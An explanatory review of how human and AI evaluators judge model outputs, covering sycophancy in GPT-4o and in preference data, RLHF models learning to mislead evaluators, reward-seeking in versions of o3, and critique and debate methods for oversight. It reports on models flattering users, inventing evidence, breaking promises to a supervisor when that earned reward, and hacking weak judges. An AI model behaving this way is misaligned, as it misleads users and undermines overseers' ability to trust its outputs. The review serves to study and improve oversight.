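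The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users reward flattery, a model trained partly on their ratings will flatter them, and a trial that counts their ratings will make the flattery look like an improvement. The testers could notice something wrong because they were comparing the model with written guidelines for its behaviour, which discouraged sycophancy, and not just reporting whether they liked it.

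OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the user numbers look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It did not promise to stop using thumbs ratings, which it still considered useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

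### What everyday use can add

Platforms have good reasons to keep learning from behaviour, since few users give explicit feedback. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez et al., 2026) cites an estimate that only 1 to 3% of users rate chatbot answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and earlier research suggesting that frequent requests for feedback annoy people. The few who respond may also differ from everyone else. Behavioural data includes users who give no feedback, and it can reveal preferences that people would struggle to put into words.

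Chatbots produce fewer clicks than search engines, so Chang and his co-authors looked for other signals. They had 59 online workers ask language models about topics of their choice, and used webcams and the browser to record each worker's gaze and mouse position ten times a second. In 695 tasks, the worker compared two answers side by side. Models that saw only the text predicted the worker's choice about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A model that also used mouse and eye movements reached 64%. People tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred and to read further into it.

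The 64% accuracy is probably a little high, because the researchers picked the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the test examples. Accuracy was 61% with every feature included. Mouse data mattered more than eye-tracking data, mainly for long answers, where readers have to move the pointer to scroll.

Chang and colleagues then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models, and had another AI model score the answers from 1 to 10. Training on predictions from text alone raised the average score by 0.12, while training on predictions from text and mouse movements, without eye movements, raised it by 0.35. Training directly on the workers' stated choices raised it by only 0.11, but part of that gap may arise because the predictions came with a measure of confidence that the training method could use, which the stated choices lacked. The model that used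 mouse movements was also trained to predict those same choices, so it would reproduce any bias the workers shared. Collecting mouse movements takes no effort from users, but it puts their privacy at risk because a company could do it without their knowledge.

A follow-up message such as "make it shorter" is more informative than a pause over a paragraph because the user says what they want changed. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) uses these requests to adapt a model to each user. The method measures the difference between the model's internal activity during its first answer and during an answer it gives after the user's request. A single difference might reflect only the topic of that conversation, so the method averages the differences over many conversations. The average should keep what the user asks for repeatedly, such as more steps in a derivation, and the method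 adds it to the model's internal activity when the model answers new questions.

In tests on new topics, the best version raised one model's chess-style rating from 1364 to 1605 and a larger model's from 1342 to 1592. Under the usual chess formula, gaps of that size mean winning about 80% of comparisons. However, a language model simulated the 40 users from public LinkedIn profiles, and another language model, given the same profiles, judged the answers. Real people are less consistent, and their follow-ups often just move on to the next part of a task.

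The method also assumes that people's corrections, on average, make the next answer more satisfying to them. This is plausible for corrections to length and layout. But if someone kept asking the model to be less critical of their business plan, they would also be more satisfied, and their assistant would gradually learn to flatter them.

### Are people's answers the right yardstick?

Both audits evaluate a feed by what people say about themselves, and their results differ partly because the questions were different. In one, Twitter users answered questions about individual tweets and slightly preferred the ranking's choices overall. In the other, X users described their values in general, and the feed was found to promote values that didn't match theirs. That mismatch doesn't establish that users regret what they read, since a person who puts caring at the top of the list may still want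 to read about a war.

People also give answers that make them look good. Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than statements, both for this reason and because what people say often fails to predict what they do. Giving coins to a fact-checking site is easier than reading it. Kim and his co-authors used invented people partly to reduce the pressure to look good, but as a result they learned less about what participants wanted for themselves.

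Not every bias is impulsive. Milli and colleagues compare their results with a study of Facebook in which ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. In their own study, it increased people's exposure to their own political group. People may favour their own party deliberately, in which case asking them to reflect for a moment on each post will not remove the bias.

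A third option is to ask people afterwards. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with others based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but they felt the second kind was a better use of their time and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. Someone who has just read an article can judge it from experience instead of guessing, though they may still not know whether it was true.

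## Where unaided judgements go wrong

Asking people for their judgement avoids having to guess why they clicked on something, but their judgements are sometimes wrong. If an AI system learns from many people's answers, the damage from these mistakes depends on whether people tend to make the same ones.

### Noise and bias

Suppose evaluators choose between two answers, only one of which is correct. Each evaluator picks the correct one 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of 101 such evaluators is right about 98% of the time, because the correct answer gets about 61 votes on average and seldom gets fewer than 51. But if the question is misleading, so that each evaluator is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

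| Number of evaluators | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

When people's answers are pooled, some errors cancel out (noise) and others accumulate (bias). More data reduces noise but makes a biased answer look more certain. It can also hide the bias by raising overall accuracy. If one question in ten is misleading, going from one evaluator to the majority vote of 101 raises overall accuracy from 58% to 88%, while accuracy on the misleading questions falls from 40% to 2%. A reward model trained on enough single votes behaves much like the majority, since it learns to give a higher score to whichever answer most evaluators would pick.

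In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) discovered by accident that panel size was affecting accuracy. For one set of factual questions, older data included about seven unaided evaluators per question, while only about three evaluators had help from an AI system. The larger panels voted more accurately, so the help looked harmful until the researchers removed the extra votes.

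Unaided panels of three evaluators were right on 62.5% of 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety, such as whether a model was lying or an agent's plan was dangerous. Claude Sonnet, one of the AI models tested, was right on 65.3%. Based on the published overlaps, the panels were right on about 76% of the questions Sonnet got right but only 37% of those it got wrong. The evaluators had not seen Sonnet's answers, so the most likely reason is that many questions are hard for both. Some questions had more than two possible answers, so 37% is not necessarily worse than guessing. But the evaluators were less reliable on the questions Sonnet got wrong, which are the kind where a model trained on their judgements would most need correcting.

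### The robot hand

Even a careful evaluator can be wrong when they see only part of what happened. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots with an early version of RLHF, in which people watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better one. One robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but it learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping from that angle.

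The robot hand learned to hover without any awareness of the evaluators, because training strengthened whatever movements led to clips that people liked, and hovering was easier than grasping. Hiring more evaluators would not have helped, because they would all have watched the same footage. The researchers instead added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

### Too little time to check

Evaluators may also have all the information they need but lack the time or skill to use it. The best-known experiment on this, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024), used small models from 2023. One model chose between two answers to each question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. Another model wrote programs. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether each program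 worked, and could run it on tests of their own.

Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users ask questions and compare two chatbots' answers. They had too little human data to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

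After training, people approved more of the models' answers, although the answers were barely more often correct.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
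| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, evaluators caught 59% of wrong answers before training and 35% afterwards. If all the wrong answers had been equally convincing, a large panel would have caught nearly all of them before training and almost none afterwards. Training in effect moved the evaluators from the 60% column of the earlier table to an accuracy lower than that of the 40% column.

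Evaluators put in slightly more effort after the model was trained, spending 558 seconds on each program, up from 540, and writing slightly more tests. But the programs had become harder to read, and incorrect ones often passed every test the evaluator wrote. In the reading task, the trained model invented more plausible evidence, and one evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of its made-up statistics. When Wen and colleagues used actual correctness as the reward, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

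It is much less clear that ordinary RLHF has this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that major bugs may explain much of the reported effect. The training code cut most of the passages so short that the model could not have found the answer, and the reward model did not receive the passage at all. A model trained this way has little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing. When they fixed these problems in the Chatbot Arena version and switched to a model that could process longer texts, correctness rose along with the reward. They did not repeat the tests on people.

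Wen and colleagues replied that cutting long texts is common in practice, and that real evaluators often can't check a long article either. The criticism applies less to the programming result, since the code cut off only about 30% of the problem descriptions. The experiment is reasonable evidence of what happens when the source of the reward can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones. It is weak evidence about how often that happens when developers train a model competently, and the one attempt to repeat the training with a newer model produced the opposite result.

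### A liking for agreement

Some errors arise because evaluators favour answers they enjoy hearing. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere studied HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons that Anthropic had used to train its models. They found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, according to the summary in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026). Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) that this held even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities.

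Newer models still agree too readily. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 test of seven families of models, in which a remark like "I believe the answer is X" led them to agree with a wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average, with a range of 46.6% to 95.1%. In another test, 11 models backed whichever side the user took in 48% of moral conflicts. These results don't establish that evaluators caused this behaviour.

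Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) re-examined the evaluators' choices in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They point out that agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophancy. They had an AI model judge whether each user's claim was sound and how strongly each answer agreed with it. The model's judgements of whether the agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human readers on 92% of a sample of 299 answers.

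They compared three collections of human judgements. For HH-RLHF, paid workers chose the more helpful answer as if they had made the request themselves. Chatbot Arena contains votes from its users. Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries, collected to study differences in values. Each figure below is the percentage of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

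| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Factual and valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal, and contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Moral or interpersonal, and invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In many comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable. When they differed, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was for agreement with claims that deserved it. The 2023 finding therefore holds in a weaker form, since only some groups of evaluators prefer flattery, and only on some subjects. The preference was clearest among Chatbot Arena's users when someone was in the wrong in a moral or personal matter.

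Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that even when most users in the training data are right, a reward model may learn simply that agreement is good, and then also reward agreement with users who are wrong.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that evaluators differ because some of them judge answers to their own questions. These people may hold the misconception behind the question, so an answer that agrees with them also looks true. Independent evaluators are less likely to hold it. The large figure for Chatbot Arena, where voters write their own questions, fits this conjecture, but the three collections differ in too many other ways to test it.

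### From a slight preference to a habit

A small bias in the evaluators can become a large one in the model. Shapira and colleagues work out when this happens for RLHF with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the simplest case, every answer that agrees with a user's false belief has the same reward, and every answer that corrects it has another. If the gap between these rewards is g, then

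odds of agreeing after training = odds before × exp(k × g)

Here k is the strength of the training, which rises as the penalty for drifting falls. Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and evaluators prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, exp(g) is 60/40, or 1.5, so each extra unit of k multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5.

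| Strength of training (k) | How often the model agrees with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

If evaluators had preferred the correction in 60% of comparisons, the same training at k = 10 would have reduced agreement to under 1%. Like the vote of a large panel, training thus turns a modest majority into near-certainty in whichever direction it leans. The starting model also matters, since one that agreed with the false belief 0.1% of the time would do so only about 5% of the time after training at k = 10.

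Real rewards vary from answer to answer, so the average can mislead. Suppose a model initially agrees half the time, and every correction scores 1. Among the agreeing answers, 99% score 0 and 1% are unusually charming and score 5. Corrections therefore score far better on average. Training at k = 1 slightly reduces agreement, to 48%, but training at k = 2 raises it to 97%, nearly all of it charming. A developer who checked the average scores, or tested the model after a little training, would have seen nothing wrong.

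Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken opinion to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on about 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others. The theory predicts this pattern, and OpenAI's sycophancy problem with GPT-4o in 2025 is also consistent with it.

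### Models that aim for the grade

In Shapira's account, training strengthens whichever answers happen to score well, so the model needs no concept of an evaluator. More capable models can also infer what the grader rewards and aim for it, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls "reward-seeking". This is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that aims to do what its developers intended behave differently only where the grader rewards the wrong things.

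Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents that described the grader as rewarding task completion by any means and OpenAI's leadership as valuing honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. They used documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to its supervisor.

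This experiment used two versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The earlier version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the later version, the figures were 87% and 9%. During training, the model's honesty came to depend much more on what it thought would earn a reward. Across 14 coding tests with milder conflicts, such as which style of code to use, the later versions also sided more with the grader on average, though the strength of the trend varied by test.

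These experiments used an automated scorer, so they do not directly measure how models treat human evaluators. The versions of o3 tested also lacked safety training that the released model had. But the same strategy would work on people. A model that finds its evaluators' weaknesses only by trial and error will miss many of them, while one that can predict what an evaluator will approve could exploit a weakness the first time it mattered.

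### Five bottlenecks

*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris and colleagues, includes problems like these in a broader list of five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased and context-sensitive judgement, limited attention and throughput, expertise-limited verification, limited counterfactual reasoning, and plural and contested values. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also proposes experiments in its research agenda *Cognitive Science*. The agenda is organised differently, but many of its questions concern the same bottlenecks.

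Evaluators have biases besides a liking for agreement. Voudouris and colleagues' workshop proposal mentions that adding an irrelevant third option can change which of two options people prefer, that seeing a number can pull their later estimates towards it, and that people often stop looking once they find something good enough. UK AISI suggests pooling several evaluators' answers and giving more weight to confident ones. Pooling helps with noise, as the 101 evaluators showed, but weighting by confidence helps only if people are less sure when they are wrong. In Wen's reading task, training the model led evaluators to approve more wrong answers with complete confidence.

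Attention is limited because there are far more outputs than people to check them. Giving evaluators longer than Wen's three minutes might improve each judgement, but they would make fewer of them. UK AISI wants to know whether that would be worthwhile, and whether evaluators can tell which answers deserve the time. In theory, they should decide quickly on the very easy answers and on the very hard ones, where more thought would make little difference.

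Extra time does little to help evaluators who lack the expertise to verify an answer. People often judge human experts by their tone or by how crisply they explain things, and UK AISI's agenda includes the question of whether AI systems show similar signs. Wen's results suggest caution, because training can improve those signs without improving the answers. UK AISI also proposes letting evaluators question the model or having other AI systems help them.

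Counterfactual reasoning means working out what would have happened otherwise. If an assistant advises someone with back pain to wait and the pain goes away, an evaluator might rate the advice highly because they see only that outcome, even though treatment might have worked in half the time.

When values are contested, however, the evaluators may not be making a mistake. UK AISI's experiments and the calculation with 101 evaluators are both based on the assumption that each output has a true quality that someone could in principle discover. If 60 of those evaluators think an assistant should help a family hide a diagnosis from a dying relative and 41 think it should not, the minority may have understood the case perfectly well.

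## Critiques, decomposition and debate as help for evaluators

The faulty programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment often passed every test that evaluators wrote, but anyone who already knew about the bug could have suggested the right test in seconds. Scalable oversight is meant to provide this kind of help. AI systems point out what an evaluator would otherwise miss, and the evaluator still gives the verdict. The approach works only if checking a reported flaw is much easier than finding it.

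### Critiques and smaller questions

The simplest kind of help is a written critique. Suppose a model has written a program that lists customers by surname. The evaluator sees the task, the program and a note in which a second AI system, the critic, claims that the program drops a customer whenever two people share a surname. The evaluator can check this without trusting the critic, by running the program on a list with two Smiths.

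Ideally, designers would reward the critic only for flaws that turn out to be real. If they rewarded it whenever the evaluator lowered the program's score, the critic would also learn to describe convincing but imaginary flaws. The evaluator has a harder job when the critic reports nothing, since the program may be sound or the critic may have missed a bug.

OpenAI researchers led by William Saunders tried critiques of summaries in 2022, and OpenAI researchers tried critiques of code in 2024 with a model called CriticGPT. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critiques helped people find flaws, but the critics sometimes reported problems that did not exist. Saunders and his team also found that larger models were better critics but produced answers that were harder to criticise, so it isn't obvious that critics will keep up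 as models improve.

Some answers are too large for anyone to check whole, so decomposition splits them into parts. Suppose an evaluator has to decide whether a new bus timetable for a city would work. A helper might ask whether every driver gets a legal break, whether each bus is in the right place for its next trip, and whether passengers have time to change at the station. If a question is still too hard, the helper splits it again. The evaluator sees the questions with proposed answers, and the helper earns its reward on questions where the evaluator can tell a good answer from a bad one. The evaluator also has to check that the list of questions is complete. The list above, for example, omits whether the city has enough buses. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* mentions two proposals of this general kind, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling.

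The chance of a mistake grows with the number of parts. If mistakes are independent, an evaluator who judges each of ten parts correctly 95% of the time gets all ten right only about 60% of the time. Checking every part also takes time, even when only one is wrong. Debate reduces this work by giving an opponent a reason to find the weakest part.

### The passport

Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. Two systems, often copies of the same model, give different answers to a question and take turns arguing. A judge reads the transcript and picks the debater that gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser.

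*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the example of an assistant that helps someone choose a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The debater for Alaska objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The other replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debater for Alaska has no answer, and Bali wins.

The person may know little about either place, but now only has to check whether the expedited service takes two weeks and whether the trip is further away than that. If the flight left in ten days, the same fact would have decided the debate in favour of Alaska.

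The judge can ignore most other considerations because the debaters had a reason to raise the strongest ones. The debater for Alaska could have objected that Bali is too hot, but the other would have replied that this person prefers too hot to too cold. The debater for Alaska could also have argued that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, but that would have failed because it is January. If a debater that is good at predicting which arguments will win chooses the passport argument and still loses, its other arguments would probably have lost too. With three possible moves at each turn, the judge of a ten-turn debate reads only one of 59,049 possible debates.

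This reasoning fails if the debaters overlook important arguments, or if a dishonest debater gives an argument with so many steps that its opponent can't find the false one. Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues tried to solve the second problem in 2025 by changing the rules of debate. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would improve the judgements of people above some threshold of ability and worsen those of people below it, because debaters could exploit a weak judge's biases.

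### How researchers measure the help

To test whether help works, researchers need questions whose answers they know but the evaluators don't. Non-experts answer the questions with and without help from an AI system, and the researchers compare both sets of answers with those of experts or a reliable source. Researchers call this set-up sandwiching because the AI system's ability lies between that of the non-experts and the experts.

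Debate studies usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer the researchers assign it. The assigned answer is correct half the time, so an evaluator who believed every consultant would be right 50% of the time, the same as guessing between two answers. Consultancy stands in for ordinary RLHF, where evaluators hear only from the model they are judging.

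Many early studies of debate used short stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by FAR.AI. The debaters had read the story and the judge had not, but the debaters could show the judge quotations certified as genuine. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when skilled people debated, but not when GPT-4 did. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters, and non-expert human judges reached up to 88% accuracy.

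The gains appeared mainly when the story was hidden from the judge. Elasky and colleagues point out that they shrank when the judge could read it, which suggests that the debaters helped largely by finding evidence. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on questions with no hidden text and found that debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. Hiding the story is a convenient way to give debaters an advantage, but a person supervising a more capable AI system may have all the documents and still not understand them.

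### Claims about COVID-19

People often have an opinion before they hear any arguments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical masks. Someone who believes that masks work might wrongly reject it.

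Participants first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They then had three rounds of discussion with either two copies of GPT-4o arguing for opposite answers or one copy acting as a consultant, and could ask questions. Afterwards, they judged the claim again. The AI systems had reference sources that the participants could not see. Each method had 448 sessions, which gave these percentages of correct judgements before and after:

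| Participants | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. Rahman and colleagues also report benefits of 15.2 and 4.7 points respectively, but these are the gaps between debate and consultancy after the discussion. The first gap is large mainly because consultancy made people with mainstream views less accurate. The gap for sceptics could be due to chance.

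The poor results for consultancy depend on how often the consultant was wrong. Across the published subgroups combined, people were right about 84% of the time after talking to a consultant that defended the correct answer, and about 37% of the time after talking to one that defended the wrong answer. With the same level of trust in the consultant, people would have been as accurate as with debate if it had been right 70% of the time, and about 79% accurate if it had been right 90% of the time. Elasky and colleagues also note that making an AI system defend an answer it would not endorse can put consultancy at an unfair disadvantage.

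Debate's advantage is that it doesn't depend on the AI system usually being right. When the consultant was wrong, which is when supervision matters most, 63% of people's final answers were wrong too, compared with 30% of answers after debate.

Debate also left people with more realistic confidence than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between someone's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Participants scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who knew nothing and always said 50% would score 0.25, only slightly worse than participants did after debate and considerably better than they did after consultancy.

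### Supersonic aircraft and other inventions

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent trial in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They analysed judgements by 507 people about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. The debaters' advantage was that they knew more about these subjects than most people do, rather than that they could read a text hidden from the judges.

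Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two more specific statements. In this example, the true one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so held back an existing market. The false one was that the country paid for research into supersonic travel and concluded that it wasn't viable.

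In the debate group, participants read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with at most 100 words per turn, and then chose again. One debater pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. That could have settled the matter, as the passport did, but participants were not allowed to look anything up, so they had to decide which debater's account was more believable.

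Two other groups read debates and answered again. They then discussed the question, one group with other people and the other with two AI systems. The table gives their answers before that discussion. Guessing between the two statements would be right 50% of the time.

| What people received | Participants | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
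| Debate, before discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before discussion with AI systems | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |

Carro and colleagues found that 19 people in the debate group changed from the wrong answer to the right one and only 4 changed the other way, a statistically significant improvement. In the consultancy group, where each person heard from one persuasive adviser, 16 people changed to the right answer and 18 changed to the wrong one. The advice did not make the group more accurate, but it raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger increase than in the debate group.

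The 16-point gain from debate is probably an overestimate, because that group happened to start well below 50%. Its final score of 53 out of 92 is also less impressive than the gain, since 92 people guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Across the three groups that read a debate and answered the same question again, 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Guessing would almost never produce so high a final score in a group of that size. The 10-point gain is also close to Rahman and colleagues' 7 points, although people in the two trials judged very different claims.

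Much of the improvement came from people whose general belief was wrong, such as those who thought nobody had built reliable supersonic aircraft. In the debate group, their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so they were still wrong more often than right.

The last row of the table shows whether people could use what they had learned on related questions. After reading the debate about American policy, they might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Someone who now believed that supersonic airliners had existed should find this easier. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, because accuracy was nearly the same as in the ordinary debate group. But the accuracy of 58.4% was not significantly above guessing, and the questions asked before and after the debate were different. The trial therefore provides only weak evidence that correcting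 one mistake helps people avoid related ones.

### Combining three people's answers

The highest accuracy in the human trial, 65.3%, came from combining the votes of people who had read the same debate. The researchers sorted existing answers into 72 groups of three, so the people in each group never met. A simple majority was right in 62.5% of groups. Weighting votes by confidence raised this to 65.3%, a difference of only two groups.

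Random errors cancelling out would explain most of that benefit, since a majority vote of three independent people is right 62.8% of the time if each person is right 58.6% of the time. Before the debates, a simple majority vote in the same groups was right only 43.1% of the time.

Confident people were more often right in this trial. After reading a debate, people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. A designer could accept those answers and send the rest to an expert, but only 28% of answers met a stricter threshold of 85. This approach might not work if the model had been trained to sound convincing, as in Wen's experiment.

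People who had read a debate then discussed the question in small groups for three to ten minutes, but this barely changed their accuracy (63.0% before, 62.2% after).

Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them. They also acknowledge that the questions were simple in form and required little step-by-step reasoning. Participants had to recognise which of two short claims was true, which is easier than checking a long proof or a month's work by an AI agent, yet about four in ten were wrong after the debate. At that accuracy, one person's verdict would be a poor safeguard for an important decision, though many such verdicts could still be useful training data if the mistakes were mostly random.

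### When one critique is enough

Trials with people are slow, so most recent experiments use a weaker AI model as the judge. Carro and colleagues also ran their debates with AI judges, and the results were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while a small model, Gemma-3-4b, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models' training data probably already included many of the facts, so the debates added less new information. Results with AI judges are therefore an unreliable guide to results with people, and vice versa.

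These experiments can separate the parts of a debate. Elasky and colleagues had one model solve programming problems and visual puzzles, and a second copy of it say whether it agreed with the solution and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the first model defended its solution with no critic. Unlike the consultants in the human trials, it was defending an answer it had reached itself.

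The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models tested and made no measurable difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to mistakes about correct and incorrect solutions. In the three pairs that improved, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many correct solutions as they did without the critic.

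Letting the two sides reply to each other added no measurable benefit. A single critique gave the judge nearly all of the gain and requires less computation. The critique helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the judge tended to treat the critic's disagreement as an opinion to report. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. After adding mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), they concluded that the judge needs a certain level of ability to benefit, much as Irving and Askell had suspected of people.

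Before relying on critiques, a developer could test whether human evaluators are less accurate than the critic and whether they check its claims (by running the test with two Smiths, for example) rather than just accepting them. If either condition fails, the critique will probably not help them.

### Training models by debate

In the human trials, the debaters learned nothing from winning or losing. The original proposal was to use the judge's verdicts as rewards, which demands much more of the judge because debaters can learn to exploit any mistake the judge makes repeatedly.

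In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on difficult mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model gives the ratings that people give in RLHF.) The researchers knew the answers but used them only to measure progress. In each debate, one copy of the trained model solved a problem and another copy criticised the solution. The judge then gave eight separate verdicts. If six favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

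Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge. Its rewards kept rising while its solutions became less accurate. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that appeared to come from the judge. With a critic, the judge's verdicts and the solver's solutions stayed accurate for much longer.

The best accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without debate and training on the answers. The 2-point gain is small, and the greater benefit was that accuracy with debate did not collapse after its peak. Without an answer key, developers would not know when to stop training, so a method that deteriorates after its peak could leave them with a much worse model than they realised.

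These results required careful design. In early runs, the critic won nearly every debate by writing at great length, until Kenton and colleagues limited it to between 50 and 150 words. They had also told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did, because it got no reward for agreeing. Asking the solver to set out its work in numbered steps without a critic did worse than the ordinary method, which suggests that breaking an answer into parts is not enough unless someone looks for the faulty part.

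A smaller experiment by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, had a less reassuring result. They also trained models to solve mathematics problems and criticise solutions. With a weak judge, solutions improved more than they did without a critic. But in the version with the most turns, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 steps of training. This happened because the critic learned to condemn every solution forcefully and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones.

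The solver could still improve because training compares several attempts at the same problem. If the judge rejects most solutions but rejects correct ones slightly less often, correct solutions still receive more reward on average. A judge can therefore be useful for training even when its individual verdicts are poor. The reported curves come from one training run per method, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

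More rounds of argument may help the judge withstand this pressure. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, approximated training by generating many answers and keeping those the judge liked best. When this process favoured answers that exploited the judge, adding rounds of debate reduced the problem. But selecting the most successful critiques in the same way helped little more than using an ordinary critic.

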